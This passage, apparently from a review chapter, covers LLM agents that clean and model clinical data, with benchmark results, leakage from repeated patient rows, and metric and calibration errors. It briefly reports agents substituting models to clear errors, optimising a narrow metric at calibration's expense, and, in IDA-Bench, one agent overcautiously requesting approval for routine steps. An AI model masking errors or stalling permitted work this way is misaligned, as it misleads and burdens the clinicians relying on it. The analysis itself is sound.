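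The other systems did not get the same help. Data Interpreter can't converse with a user. OpenHands can, according to the comparison above, but its unassisted runs had no equivalent exchange. The lung cancer task offers a partial check, because Saveliev and colleagues also ran some systems with the leaking columns excluded for them. Data Interpreter, OpenHands and the smallest version of CliMB-DC then each gave valid results in 80% of runs, compared with none before. So on this task, giving one piece of advice beforehand achieved most of what the full system achieved through conversation. But the full system found the columns itself, while anyone giving advice beforehand has to know about them already.

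The mortgage task came closer to equal treatment. Every system received definitions of default, time to default and the codes for missing values, but the transcript shows a user also telling CliMB-DC which files to stack and which column to join them on. CliMB-DC and OpenHands each completed 60% of their runs, and both failed to combine the data files in the rest. CliMB-DC's models were much better, with a C-index of 0.816 against 0.592 for OpenHands. Both reduced versions of CliMB-DC failed every time, which is good evidence that the coordinator and tools together help.

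The experiments show that the combination of planning, tools, prepared episodes and a cooperative user can work, but not how much the user added. Running CliMB-DC with the reply "use your own judgement" to every question would help to measure the user's contribution. Giving the full system all the user's answers at the start would show whether it matters that they came during the run.

### Human guidance followed by automation

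Daull, Bellot and colleagues (2025), in *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building*, varied the amount of human involvement, though on a different kind of task. Their system writes small programs that turn a title and an abstract into a full research document. One agent selects the next program to build, another codes it, a third evaluates it, and a fourth stores it if it works. A person can step in before or after any agent runs, for instance to change an instruction, correct the output or choose between candidates.

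Ten young data scientists guided the system in sessions of 60 minutes. The score combined several measures of how closely the generated documents resembled real ones. Daull and colleagues ran each arrangement three times:

| Use of the 60 minutes | Average score | Best score | Similarity of outline | Similarity of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation only | 36.8 | 38.8 | 0.412 | 0.368 |
| Human involvement throughout | 33.5 | 34.1 | 0.368 | 0.412 |
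| 30 minutes with a human, then 30 automatic | 42.3 | 54.9 | 0.487 | 0.496 |
| 50 minutes with a human, then 10 automatic | 46.9 | 59.2 | 0.567 | 0.674 |

Full human involvement did slightly worse than full automation, but replacing its last ten minutes with automation added 13.4 points. Both mixed arrangements averaged more than the best fully automatic run of any length, which scored 39.6. The ranking of the two mixed arrangements is uncertain because each had three runs, and the top one's best score was 12 points above its average.

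Working together probably helped because people supplied facts the agents couldn't discover efficiently, and the agents then wrote and tested programs faster than a tired person could. About 80% of the human effort went into the coding stage. For example, participants told the system which databases it could reach or where to find the access keys. After one participant supplied such missing details, the coding agent produced valid requests on its next attempt.

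This supports asking for guidance early, but it may not apply to clinical data. The participants were not domain experts, and resemblance to a reference document is a safer target than predictive performance. If the nurse left after 50 minutes without mentioning ICU days, ten minutes of automatic search could easily select a model with the leak.

Early guidance can also be wrong, and Daull and colleagues found that mistaken feedback at the start could spread and grow through the later work. They call for a way to remove it from the system's memory. Backtracking may not be enough to do this. CliMB-DC can restore earlier data, but it keeps the history so that it doesn't repeat failed steps. If a clinician gives the wrong unit for creatinine, that remark may stay in the history, and the coordinator could make the same error again after the data is restored.

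### Benchmarks with a simulated expert

Real experts are expensive and respond differently each time, so benchmarks of guided analysis use a language model in their place. *ConDABench* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent asks for the information it needs. It uses 1,420 questions from 338 published data analyses. For each question, a model reconstructed code that leads to the published answer. The simulated user can read this code but not the answer, and gives details only when asked.

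One question is about the correlation between budget and rating in low-budget horror films. The published value, −0.1259, appears only if "low-budget" means under $1,000,000, a limit the question omits. An agent that asks the simulated user will learn the limit, but if it picks its own and gives a final answer, the conversation ends and the user does not correct it. Dutta and colleagues found that newer models solved more of the questions but were not necessarily better at those that required a long exchange. When people checked 275 of the questions, about 93% needed no correction.

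IDA-Bench tests whether an agent follows guidance that arrives in stages. Li and colleagues turned each of 25 recent Kaggle notebooks into a prediction task and gave a simulated user notes on the original analyst's decisions. Some of the notes resemble what a domain expert would know. In a task about passengers on a fictional spaceship, a blank in a spending column means that the passenger spent nothing. The user reveals this knowledge gradually, when the agent asks or does something that conflicts with it. The agent succeeds if its predictions score at least as well as the original notebook's.

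Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each succeeded on 10 of the 25 tasks. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on six, DeepSeek-R1 on three and o3 on one. These models are more than a year old, so the pass rates are weak evidence about current agents. The scoring would be flawed even with newer models, because an agent that predicts well passes even if it ignores the user, and one that follows every instruction can still narrowly fail. Li and colleagues also had another model check the simulated user's messages and found that some contradicted the original analysis, for instance by suggesting a different type of model.

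The agents' behaviour is more informative than their pass rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about five exchanges with the user per task and often pressed ahead before the user had said anything useful, so it missed information it needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 18 exchanges. It kept asking for approval, even for routine cleaning, and sometimes reached the limit of 30 before it had finished. Li and colleagues call the first style overconfident and the second overcautious, but they had instructed every agent to get the user's explicit consent before any consequential change to the data, so Gemini was arguably doing as it was told. A clinician with 20 minutes would find either agent frustrating, because Claude wouldn't give her time to mention the lactate blanks and Gemini might use up her time on trivial questions before reaching them.

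## Defining the rows, the outcome and the measure of success

A clinician with 20 minutes to spare should spend the first few on what the model will predict, and for whom. The agent needs this before it cleans anything, because deleting a repeated row or an early death can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. For the invented hospital, the answers might be:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
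| What does one row stand for? | One hospital stay |
| Who belongs in the data? | Adults still in the hospital 24 hours after admission |
| What counts as the outcome? | Death before discharge from that stay |
| When does the clock start? | On arrival at this hospital, including for transfers |
| Which metric fits? | AUROC, plus a check that the predicted risks match the observed death rate |

Current agents mostly passed the five cancer-survival tasks in *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), but its designers had already chosen the patients, rows and metrics.

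### Settling the definitions

Patient 102 has two stays and so two rows, which is correct if the hospital wants a prediction for every stay, but other purposes need different rows. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-MD-bench*, had agents build models for 15 medical prediction tasks. A row is one patient in the breast-cancer tasks, one hospital visit in a diabetes task, and one hour of one patient's stay in the tasks on sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The same choice comes up in public administration, where *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tests language models on a Canadian province's records of government appointments. One step is to aggregate the records into units for analysis. A row could be an appointment, an official, or a public body in a given year. If each row is an appointment, an official appointed five times counts five times in every average.

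The prediction time helps determine which patients belong in the data. If the model makes its prediction 24 hours after admission, a patient who dies after six hours never receives one, so that stay should be excluded. If the agent leaves it in, the model may learn to predict death when a patient has very few test results, which doesn't help with patients who survive the first day. One of Zhou and colleagues' intensive-care tasks therefore includes only adults whose first stay in the unit lasted at least 24 hours.

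Even when the outcome is death, someone has to define which deaths count. In the benchmark's breast-cancer registry task, only death from breast cancer counts. A woman who dies of a heart attack is censored on that day, meaning her follow-up ended before the outcome occurred. In another breast-cancer task, the outcome is recurrence or death, so her death would count. At the invented hospital, a patient who goes home to die and does so the next morning is recorded as alive at discharge, and only a clinician can say whether the model should have flagged that patient.

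A poorly chosen starting date can also make a pipeline fail. *DoctorAgents* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly revise prediction pipelines for small clinical datasets. In one run with 58 patients, the main cause of failure, according to the system's own medical evaluation, was the choice of starting date, or anchor. With a strict rule, 55 of the 58 patients had no usable anchor or no data before it. The model then learned mostly from social circumstances, such as employment, and from the choice of treatment. A looser rule found an anchor for all 58 but, according to the evaluation, could let in data from after that date. Someone who knows the clinic could identify the date on which a doctor would consult the model.

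### Twenty records for each patient

The best example of mistaking what a row represents comes from an experiment on CliMB-DC in which Saveliev and colleagues used records of primary biliary cholangitis, a chronic disease in which the immune system destroys small bile ducts in the liver. The dataset has 43,834 records from 2,181 patients, about 20 each, and every row describes a patient at one follow-up point. The task was survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event and also uses data from censored patients.

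Suppose an agent takes each row for a separate patient and puts a random 80% of the rows in the training set. A patient with 20 records falls wholly in the training set only if all 20 land there, and the chance of that is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

or about 1%. That is roughly 25 of the 2,181 patients. The chance that all 20 land in the test set is 0.2²⁰, which is practically zero, so nearly everyone appears on both sides.

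Real patients don't all have 20 records, and uneven numbers raise the share of patients who fall wholly in the training set above 1%. If half had 5 records and half had 35, that share would be about 16%. Nearly every test row would still come from a patient with other rows in the training set. Even for a test row from a patient with only five records, the chance that none of the other four is in the training set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

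The overlap inflates the score because the model can match rows from the same person without a name or number. A particular combination of age, sex, treatment and blood results may fit only one woman, and most of it still fits her six months later. If the model has learned her outcome from the training rows, it can predict the outcome on her test rows without having learned anything about liver disease. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes this kind of leakage as inadvertent recognition, and warns that a model may perform well without learning patterns that carry over to new people.

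### Splitting by patient

The remedy is to split the patients between training and testing first, then put each row in the same set as its patient. The agent shuffles the 2,181 patient numbers, assigns the first 1,745 to training and the other 436 to testing, and checks that no number is in both sets.

The same care applies to cross-validation, which cuts the data into several parts, or folds, and tests on each in turn after training on the rest. In one of Saveliev and colleagues' logs from the liver data, a system cut the folds by row, which repeats the fault in every fold. In a correct example from *bioLeak* (2026), which presents a software package for finding leakage, 40 people with three measurements each go into five equal folds, so each fold holds all 24 rows from eight people. When the agent also uses part of the training data to choose its settings, *Model validation in machine learning*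 advises splitting that part by patient as well.

Splitting by patient doesn't require one row per patient. In the diabetes task in *Auto-MD-bench*, each row is still a hospital visit, but all of a patient's visits stay together. For data from several hospitals or years, keeping patients apart may not be enough. If the hospital plans to sell its model to other hospitals, the test patients should come from hospitals that contributed nothing to the training data. On one sepsis task, the agents' scores at a new hospital were only 41–63% of their scores without the change of hospital. (Zhou and colleagues rescale scores so that an uninformative prediction gets zero.)

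Developers can also take the decision away from the agent. *SurvBench* (2025), a program that prepares hospital records for survival analysis, always splits by patient, and users can change this only by editing its source code. That is sensible for a rule with so few exceptions. A team that doubts the split matters can run its pipeline with and without splitting by patient. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) does this with images of blood cells from leukaemia patients. It keeps the number of folds, the features and the models the same, so any consistent difference in score comes from letting one patient's cells into both the training and test sets.

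Even with a correct split, repeated visits are a problem for standard survival methods, which assume that rows are independent. A patient with 40 visits would influence the model 40 times as much as a patient with one. Keeping one row per patient solves this, but the user must then choose which row to keep. In the CliMB-DC session, the user chose each patient's last visit, which is doubtful if doctors want a prognosis at diagnosis. Nobody knows during an appointment that it will be the last, and patients who died may already have been very ill at that visit. Recognising such patients is easier than predicting, years earlier, who will become ill. The first visit would suit a prognosis at diagnosis better, and a model for use at every appointment would need all the visits and a method that allows for repeated measurements.

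### Results on the liver data

Saveliev and colleagues reported the following results for CliMB-DC, two reduced versions of it and two other systems. The last five columns show the share of runs with each type of failure, and one run could have several. Each system had five runs, so 20% means one run.

| System | C-index | Valid | Records not combined | Leakage missed | No results | Survival problem set up wrongly | Model did not converge |
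|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Interpreter | 0.789 | no | 100% | 100% | 40% | 20% | – |
| OpenHands | 0.468 | no | 100% | 100% | – | 60% | 20% |
| CliMB-DC without coordinator or tools | 0.663 | no | 100% | 80% | 60% | – | 20% |
| CliMB-DC without coordinator | 0.914 | no | 100% | 100% | – | – | – |
| CliMB-DC | 0.953 | yes | – | – | – | – | – |

The four systems with invalid results never combined a patient's records. Adding tools without a coordinator prevented crashes and raised the C-index from 0.663 to 0.914, but didn't fix this error. That makes this version the most dangerous of the five, because it finished every run and reported an excellent score for a badly defined problem. OpenHands had the same two main faults, but its C-index was below 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

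The paper does not say who judged whether a result was valid, or whether that person knew which system had produced it. This hardly matters for the four invalid results, because counting the rows per patient in the processed data requires no medical opinion. The "yes" for CliMB-DC is less certain. In the published session, the system flagged three columns as possibly revealing the outcome. The user removed one and kept "Alive_status" and "Time_bio", and "Time_bio" became the most influential variable in a model with a C-index of 0.988. An independent clinician might have rejected that model or objected to the choice of the last visit. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the other systems got the rows wrong, but weaker evidence that CliMB-DC got everything else right.

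These results come from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models may well detect repeated patients. *Auto-MD-bench* can't show whether they do, because the description of its diabetes task already states that patients can have several visits and that the hidden test data are split by patient.

### An AUROC under another name

In one of two further errors from the lung cancer task in Saveliev and colleagues' logs, the agent calculated an AUROC and labelled it C-index. On that task, OpenHands reported a wrong metric in every unassisted run, and Data Interpreter used one in 20% of its runs.

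The mistake is easy to miss because 0.5 means guessing and 1.0 means perfect ordering on both scales. But the two metrics compare different pairs of patients. Here are four invented ones:

| Patient | Time followed | State at the end | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | dead | 0.4 |
| B | 4 years | dead | 0.9 |
| C | 2 years | alive | 0.3 |
| D | 6 years | alive | 0.2 |

The AUROC compares each patient who died with each who did not. The model gives A and B higher risks than C and D, so it orders all four pairs correctly and the AUROC is 1.0. The C-index also accounts for who died first. It includes the pair A and B, which the model orders incorrectly, since A died three years earlier but has the lower risk. It leaves out B and C because C's follow-up ended after two years and nobody knows which of them lived longer. The model orders three of the four usable pairs (A–B, A–C,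 A–D and B–D) correctly, so the C-index is 0.75.

An AUROC can be a reasonable measure for survival data if it is calculated for a fixed, stated period. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) reports a C-index over all comparable pairs and separate AUROCs for periods such as one, two and seven days. The number in the lung cancer log was mislabelled, so a reader would take it as evidence about the order of events.

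The agent can detect the substitution by swapping the follow-up times of patients who died, leaving everything else unchanged, and recalculating the metric. Swapping A's and B's times raises the C-index from 0.75 to 1.0 but doesn't change the AUROC, which is calculated without the times.

Advice about the method may prevent this error but not others. When Saveliev and colleagues told OpenHands to use a Cox model, the usual starting point for survival analysis, its failures no longer included the wrong metric. But it still missed the leakage in every run, and its C-index was 0.496.

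### A model replaced after an error

In the other log, a survival model failed to converge and the agent switched to a different model. A Cox model estimates how much each variable multiplies the rate at which the event occurs. Software adjusts these multipliers repeatedly, and the model has converged when further adjustments make almost no difference.

Failure to converge is often a sign of a problem in the data. Two columns may carry the same information, or one column may separate patients who had the event from everyone else almost perfectly, so that its multiplier keeps growing. A column that gives away the outcome can cause this second problem. If an agent responds by switching to a more tolerant model, the error message disappears but the column is still used.

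The replacement may also solve a different problem. An ordinary classifier that predicts whether a patient dies treats someone last seen alive after three months the same as someone still alive after ten years. Even a program designed for survival analysis can give wrong results if the agent gets the input format wrong. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, can fit a Cox model, but it requires censored patients' follow-up times to be negative. If all the times are positive, it treats every patient as having had the event. This error occurs in Saveliev and colleagues' logs and, after two more years of model development, in *Auto-MD-bench*.

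Zhou and colleagues found errors in the handling of censored patients in 8 of 79 valid survival submissions, where "valid" means only that the file has the right format. The errors affected some of the models each agent had combined, yet all eight submissions scored higher than a simple baseline. Beating the baseline therefore does not show that an agent understood the outcome.

### When the right metric is not enough

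An agent can calculate the agreed metric correctly and still produce a model that misleads doctors, because AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose an agent sorts 100 patients by risk and replaces each prediction with the patient's position divided by 100. The order and the AUROC stay the same, but the average predicted risk becomes about 50%. In the diabetes task, which predicts return to hospital within 30 days, the true rate is about 11%.

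Similarly, some of Zhou and colleagues' agents combined several models by averaging the patients' ranks and submitted the result as probabilities. Zhou and colleagues measured the harm to calibration using expected calibration error (ECE). For the diabetes task, they sorted predictions into ten bands, took the gap in each band between the average prediction and the share of patients who had the event, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions. Two submissions for this task had AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.671, but their ECEs were 0.006 and 0.154.

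Zhou and colleagues then changed the stated goal and left the data, time limit and language model the same. Four agents attempted the diabetes task three times under each goal:

| Stated goal | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.676 | 0.172 |
| Brier score | 0.640 | 0.061 |
| AUROC and calibration error | 0.683 | 0.016 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. When the goal mentioned calibration error, no agent submitted ranks as probabilities, and the average error fell by about 90% with no loss of AUROC. This result comes from one task with 12 runs per goal, and the errors under the first goal varied widely. Still, it is fairly clear that the errors were high under the first goal because the agents optimised the goal they were given, which did not include calibration.

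Whether calibration matters depends on how people will use the prediction. If a nurse visits the ten highest-risk patients each morning, ranking the patients correctly is enough. But if a doctor must be called whenever the risk exceeds 20%, submitting percentile ranks as risks would mean calling the doctor for four in five patients. The expert can explain which use the hospital intends without knowing the name of any metric.

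### Signs and questions

A person can find signs of most of these errors without reading code. The expert can ask the agent the following questions, and should request a number or an example each time, because "yes, I checked" is hard to verify.

| Error | Sign | Question for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visits treated as patients | Far more rows than the clinic has patients | How many different patients are there, and what is the largest number of rows for one of them? |
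| Data split by row | The same patient number in training and test data | How many patients are in both sets? |
| Wrong patients included | Stays that ended before the prediction time | What is the shortest stay in the data? |
| Wrong starting date | Many missing dates, or measurements dated after the start | For this patient, which date did you use, and what had the doctor seen by then? |
| Wrong outcome | The number of events differs from what the ward remembers | Can you show me three patients you counted and three you didn't? |
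| AUROC labelled as C-index | The calculation doesn't use follow-up times | Does the result change if you swap the times of patients who died? |
| Model replaced | A convergence warning, followed by a different model name | Which model did we agree on, and why did it fail? |
| Censored patients counted as events | As many events as patients | How many patients were still free of the event when last seen? |
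| Ranks submitted as risks | An average risk near 50% for a rare outcome | What is the average predicted risk, and how many patients had the event? |

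## Cleaning values without erasing real ones

Once the clinician has settled the rows, the outcome and the metric, the agent can start cleaning individual values. Cleaning a value means deciding whether it is suspicious, whether it is wrong, and what should replace it. Software is good at spotting suspicious values, but the other two decisions often depend on facts that aren't in the table.

### Ten high potassium results

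In an invented example, a hospital file holds 1,000 potassium results, most of them between 3.5 and 5.0 mmol/L. A level above about 6.5 can stop the heart. An agent deletes the highest 1%, ten results, as outliers. Seven of them came from patients in danger, mostly with failing kidneys. The other three came from spoiled samples, where red blood cells had burst in the tube and released their potassium, raising the measured level above the patient's real one.

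If the file has no other errors, the rule found all of them, so its recall is 1.0. Its precision is 3/10, and its F1 is 2 × 0.3 × 1.0 / 1.3, or about 0.46. These scores don't look bad for an error detector, but the hospital wants to predict deaths, and the agent has removed seven of the patients most likely to die. If the agent cleans only the training data, the finished model will have to make predictions for patients on the ward with a potassium of 7.1 without having been trained on any. If it cleans the test data in the same way, the test score won't reveal the problem.

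A laboratory technician could sort out the ten results in a few minutes. Many analysers also measure how much red pigment has leaked from burst cells, and she can look for a second sample. Three of the ten might look like this:

| Potassium | What the laboratory knows | Wrong? | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | Clear sample, patient on dialysis | No | None needed |
| 7.4 | Burst cells; a second sample 40 minutes later gave 4.3 | Yes | 4.3 |
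| 6.9 | Burst cells, no second sample | Yes | Unknown |

A rule based only on the numbers would treat all three as equally suspicious. The last is the hardest to handle because the technician knows that the value is wrong but not what the right one was. Filling in the median would record a healthy potassium level that nobody measured.

### Fixed rules against agents

Fadlallah (2026), in *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, measured detection and repair separately on three datasets, covering German loan applicants, electronic health records and radiation sensors. Fadlallah planted 30 to 33 errors and five unusual but genuine values in a copy of each dataset. The errors included blanks, impossible values, invalid codes and duplicate rows.

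Seven configurations then looked for problems. One used fixed rules and no language model. Another gave a language model only a description of the data and up to ten sample rows. The remaining five gave the model a statistical summary as well, and then added one aid at a time. Each configuration ran three times on the corrupted copy of each dataset and three times on the original, for a total of 7 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 126 runs. These are the average results on the corrupted copies:

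| Configuration | Precision | Recall | F1 | Repairs aimed at a planted error | Correct replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with description and sample rows | 0.074 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed rules, no model | 0.687 | 0.484 | 0.561 | 0.770 | 0 |
| Model with statistical summary | 0.727 | 0.200 | 0.307 | 0 | 0 |
| … plus Python checks | 0.884 | 0.267 | 0.402 | 0.444 | 0.028 |
| … plus retrieved documents | 0.928 | 0.277 | 0.407 | 0.556 | 0 |
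| … plus ranking of sources | 0.804 | 0.264 | 0.376 | 0.222 | 0 |
| … plus a cautious repair policy | 0.885 | 0.302 | 0.421 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed rules found the most planted errors, almost half, while the best agent found three in ten. The agents raised fewer false alarms, and being able to run Python checks helped them more than any aid added later. The rules were also much faster, taking less than a tenth of a second per run on the original data, compared with 139 seconds for the most elaborate agent.

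Almost no repairs were correct. Of the rules' attempted repairs, 77% targeted a planted error that needed repair, but none supplied the right value. Only one configuration ever supplied one, and its average of 0.028 over nine runs is consistent with one correct repair out of four in a single run. The most cautious agent listed about 13 issues per run, made a decision about three or four of them, and never decided to change a value. It therefore did no damage, but neither did the three configurations before it, so the lack of damage can't be attributed to the cautious policy.

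The experiment probably overstates how well the rules work, because the planted errors included blanks, duplicates and out-of-range values, which such rules look for. The rules would do worse on a plausible number in the wrong unit. The experiment may also understate how well repair can work, because a third of the planted errors were blanks, and often nothing else in a table determines what a missing value was. The language model was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, so the results are a poor guide to what the best current agents can do.

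The results also provide little evidence about the seven emergencies. The agents with Python tools scored zero for preserving unusual but genuine values, but Fadlallah counts only values that an agent had noticed, so a zero can mean that it noticed none. On the original data, no expert judged whether the values the agents reported were really errors, so those runs show only how the agents behaved. In those runs, the most cautious agent referred 11% of its decisions to a human reviewer, but the experiment had no reviewer.

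### Stronger models and unfamiliar names

Larger models also find errors more easily than they repair them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, tested four recent commercial models on a standard benchmark, a table of American hospitals in which an x replaces one of the letters in a damaged value. Boston, for example, would become Bxstxn. They then made two more versions of the table with invented names, built from English words in one and from meaningless syllables in the other. The errors stayed in the same places. The table gives each model's F1 for detection and then for repair, in the columns that name or locate a hospital:

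| Model | Real names | Names from English words | Names from syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.00 / 0.88 | 0.95 / 0.50 | 0.73 / 0.16 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.98 / 0.90 | 0.97 / 0.55 | 0.72 / 0.21 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.98 / 0.78 | 0.97 / 0.55 | 0.72 / 0.19 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.62 |

Three of the models could still find most of the damaged names when the names were invented from syllables, but they could seldom restore them. Much of their apparent skill at repair was knowledge of real hospitals and towns. GPT-6.1-Sol repaired nearly everything it found. Yang and colleagues link its higher score to the regularity of the invented names, which used only 24 syllables.

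A table of films gives a clearer case. In 190 rows, the year appears as a three-year range, such as 2014 to 2016, and the middle year is correct in 88% of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the right year 91% of the time with real titles, but only 18% of the time with titles made from English words. The ranges were identical, so the model had apparently relied on knowing the films. With the made-up titles it mostly chose the first year, although always choosing the middle one would have worked much better.

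These models read 20 rows at a time and wrote their corrections directly, with little or no reasoning. An agent that runs code could search the whole table for evidence, which can make a large difference when the same hospital appears in many rows. Baran, an older repair program, scored 0.91 to 0.93 on the hospital columns, with both real and invented names, when it was given the whole table and the locations of the wrong cells. But a patient's potassium reading at nine in the morning appears only once, so searching the table can't recover it.

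A model's prior knowledge can also lead it to overwrite correct values. Yang and colleagues assigned different directors to well-known films in a table and asked models to clean it. With the standard prompt, the commercial models changed 68–100% of these directors back to the real ones. Explicitly instructing the models to rely on the table lowered this to 0–40%, depending on the model. A model might overwrite route 9 in the same way, even if a data dictionary gives its meaning.

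### Errors that no single row reveals

A value can be wrong without being unusual. In *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025) planted three systematic errors in each of three public datasets (Titanic passengers, meat consumption and hotel bookings) and asked agents to clean the training data. The agents could not change how the prediction model was trained, but they could submit a cleaned table any number of times and see how well the resulting model did on clean test data.

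The agents did best on the Titanic data, where many of the errors are visible within a single row, such as a passenger called "Mrs" who is recorded as male. They did badly when they had to compare many rows. In the hotel data, Bendinelli and colleagues had added ten days to the time between booking and arrival for every booking in 2016. Each value was plausible, and no agent noticed the shift. A laboratory that changes its creatinine units in March produces the same kind of shift in its data, though a much larger one.

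Even when the agents found an error, their repairs could be arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that some landlocked countries seemed to eat far too much fish, and it multiplied their figures by 0.3, a number with no basis in the data. The rule covered six countries, only two of which were among the eleven with planted errors. The other four kept their original figures only if those were below the cut-off the agent had chosen.

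In the hotel data, most of the Portuguese guests in 2016 and 2017 had lost their country code. Portugal was the most common country in the 2015 records, but in all but one run the agents failed to repair the gaps properly, for example by filling them with "Other". A receptionist might have explained that staff often don't record the country of local guests. Bendinelli and colleagues gave the agents a similar hint in some runs, and detailed hints generally improved the results. Vague hints sometimes did harm. A hint like "Careful with lactate" names a column without explaining what is wrong with it, and an agent might then make a bad repair to a column it would otherwise have left alone.

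People don't necessarily find such errors easily. Two data scientists who could program but had no special knowledge of hotels tried the same tasks, with an hour for each dataset. They improved the Titanic score by 6.2% and didn't improve the hotel score. With ten times the usual token budget, Gemini 2.0 Flash improved the Titanic score by 8.9% and the hotel score by 1.9%. All the models in this experiment are old. A current agent that plots each column by year may well find the ten extra days, but someone would still have to explain them.

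### People correct a sample, a program cleans the rest

*TABCLEAN* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model away from most of the data. A person first corrects a sample of 110 to 369 rows, which takes one to two hours. Agents compare the original and corrected versions, write a Python program that reproduces the corrections, test it on the sample and revise it. The best version of the program then cleans the full table without the language model.

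Every rule in the program has a guard, a condition that must hold before the rule can change anything. In a table of tax records, for instance, one rule turns a rate of "7.0" into "7". Its guard accepts only whole numbers written with a zero after the point, so a rate of 1.95 stays as it is. The agents also sort possible repairs by the evidence for them:

- The correction follows from the format, as when 7:30 becomes 07:30.
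- The correction follows from other rows or columns, as when nearly every record for a town gives the same state.
- The correction requires knowledge from outside the table.

The program makes repairs of the first two kinds and leaves the third for a person. The second kind still needs care. Replacing a rare value with the majority value makes sense for the state recorded for a town, but doing the same for a patient's smoking status would erase the record of the one visit when she had stopped smoking.

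A program built from a sample of 150 rows made 118,150 correct repairs to the 200,000-row tax table and changed no clean cell. The process took under five minutes of computing and cost eight cents in model use. IterClean, which asks a language model about the values themselves, cost $93 on this table and reached an F1 of only 0.02. TabClean had the best F1 on five of six benchmarks. On the sixth, a table of hospitals, it scored 0.87 against 0.95 for the best alternatives, probably because addresses and identifiers require outside knowledge.

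Its precision was 1.00 on five benchmarks and 0.99 on the sixth. Wang and colleagues count a false positive only when the program changes a clean cell. Replacing one wrong value with another lowers recall instead. These scores are therefore good evidence that guards protect real values, but they don't show that every repair was right.

The program also can't be better than the corrections it imitates. One rule in the tax program strips leading zeros from ZIP codes, so 00627 becomes 627, because the benchmark's "clean" version does the same. American ZIP codes have five digits and can begin with zero, so the rule damages valid codes, yet the benchmark counts the results as correct. Yang and colleagues found a similar fault in Rayyan, a benchmark of biomedical articles. Of the 461 repairs for which TabClean received credit, 434 reproduced a date conversion in the reference answers. A corrected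 journal number that matched the medical database PubMed received no credit.

The person who corrects the sample should know the field, since the program will repeat any misunderstanding on every row. An expert who can't read Python can still read "remove zeros from the start of ZIP codes" and object before the program runs, which is much easier than spotting the damage among 200,000 rows.

### When the expert adds little

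On some datasets, an agent needs hardly any of this help. Saveliev and colleagues tested CliMB-DC and the other systems on predicting death from prostate cancer within ten years. The models learned from 2,000 American patients and made predictions for 2,000 British ones, so the main difficulties were the change of country and some patients whose outcomes were hard to predict. Averages are over the valid runs:

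| System | Valid runs | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Interpreter | 80% | 66.5% | 0.727 |
| OpenHands | 100% | 67.5% | 0.729 |
| LAMBDA | 100% | 67.1% | 0.726 |
| CliMB-DC without coordinator or tools | 80% | 67.8% | 0.749 |
| CliMB-DC without coordinator | 100% | 69.4% | 0.765 |
| CliMB-DC | 100% | 69.9% | 0.771 |

Every system usually gave valid results on this task, unlike on the lung cancer and liver disease tasks. CliMB-DC correctly classified about 24 more patients per thousand than OpenHands. Most of that gain remained without the coordinator, so the specialised tools probably contributed more than the planning.

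The likely explanation is that someone had already done the expert's work. The file had one record per patient, so there were no repeated visits to combine, and it had a clearly defined outcome and ten understandable columns, such as age, tumour stage and treatment. No system failed because of leakage. Experts seem to matter most when a table leaves out something users need to know to interpret it, and much less once someone has added that knowledge to the table. This comparison covers only three medical tasks, which also differ in other ways, so it supports the idea but doesn't prove it.

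The expert did have one decision to make, because CliMB-DC identified patients whose data made the outcome ambiguous and asked whether to remove them. A patient can be hard to predict because a clerk entered the wrong outcome or because the disease took an unusual course. Removing both kinds of patient may improve the average score, but the unusual cases are real, and doctors will see more of them.

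### Who loses when the cleaning is wrong

Bad cleaning affects some patients more than others. Suppose a rule replaces every extreme creatinine value with the average. Most patients' records stay the same, but patients on dialysis now look as if their kidneys are nearly healthy, so a model that predicts death will miss more deaths among them. Its overall accuracy may barely change because few patients are on dialysis.

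Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, looked for such effects in five public datasets on income, credit and heart disease. They trained 26,400 models, some on the original data and some on data cleaned by standard methods. In numeric columns, these methods replaced missing values and outliers with the column's mean, median or most common value. The researchers then compared groups defined by sex, race or age.

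One of their measures was equal opportunity, which requires the same recall in both groups. In lending, this means that creditworthy women get approved as often as creditworthy men. The percentages below are shares of the combinations of dataset, group, model and cleaning method:

| What the method repaired | Made accuracy worse | Made equal opportunity worse | Made equal opportunity better |
|---|---|---|---|
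| Missing values | 13% | 37.0% | 14.8% |
| Outliers | Nearly half | 48.7% | 3.7% |

Repairing outliers was therefore a poor choice on both counts. Guha and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the many records that the detection methods wrongly flagged. In some cases, a method flagged up to half of the records in a group.

Whether filling in missing values makes results fairer depends on how one measures fairness. When the measure was equal precision, filling them in improved fairness in 30.6% of combinations and worsened it in 22.2%. When the groups combined two attributes, for example Black women and white men, the figures were 51.9% and 5.6%. A person has to decide which measure matters for the decision at hand, because cleaning software can't.

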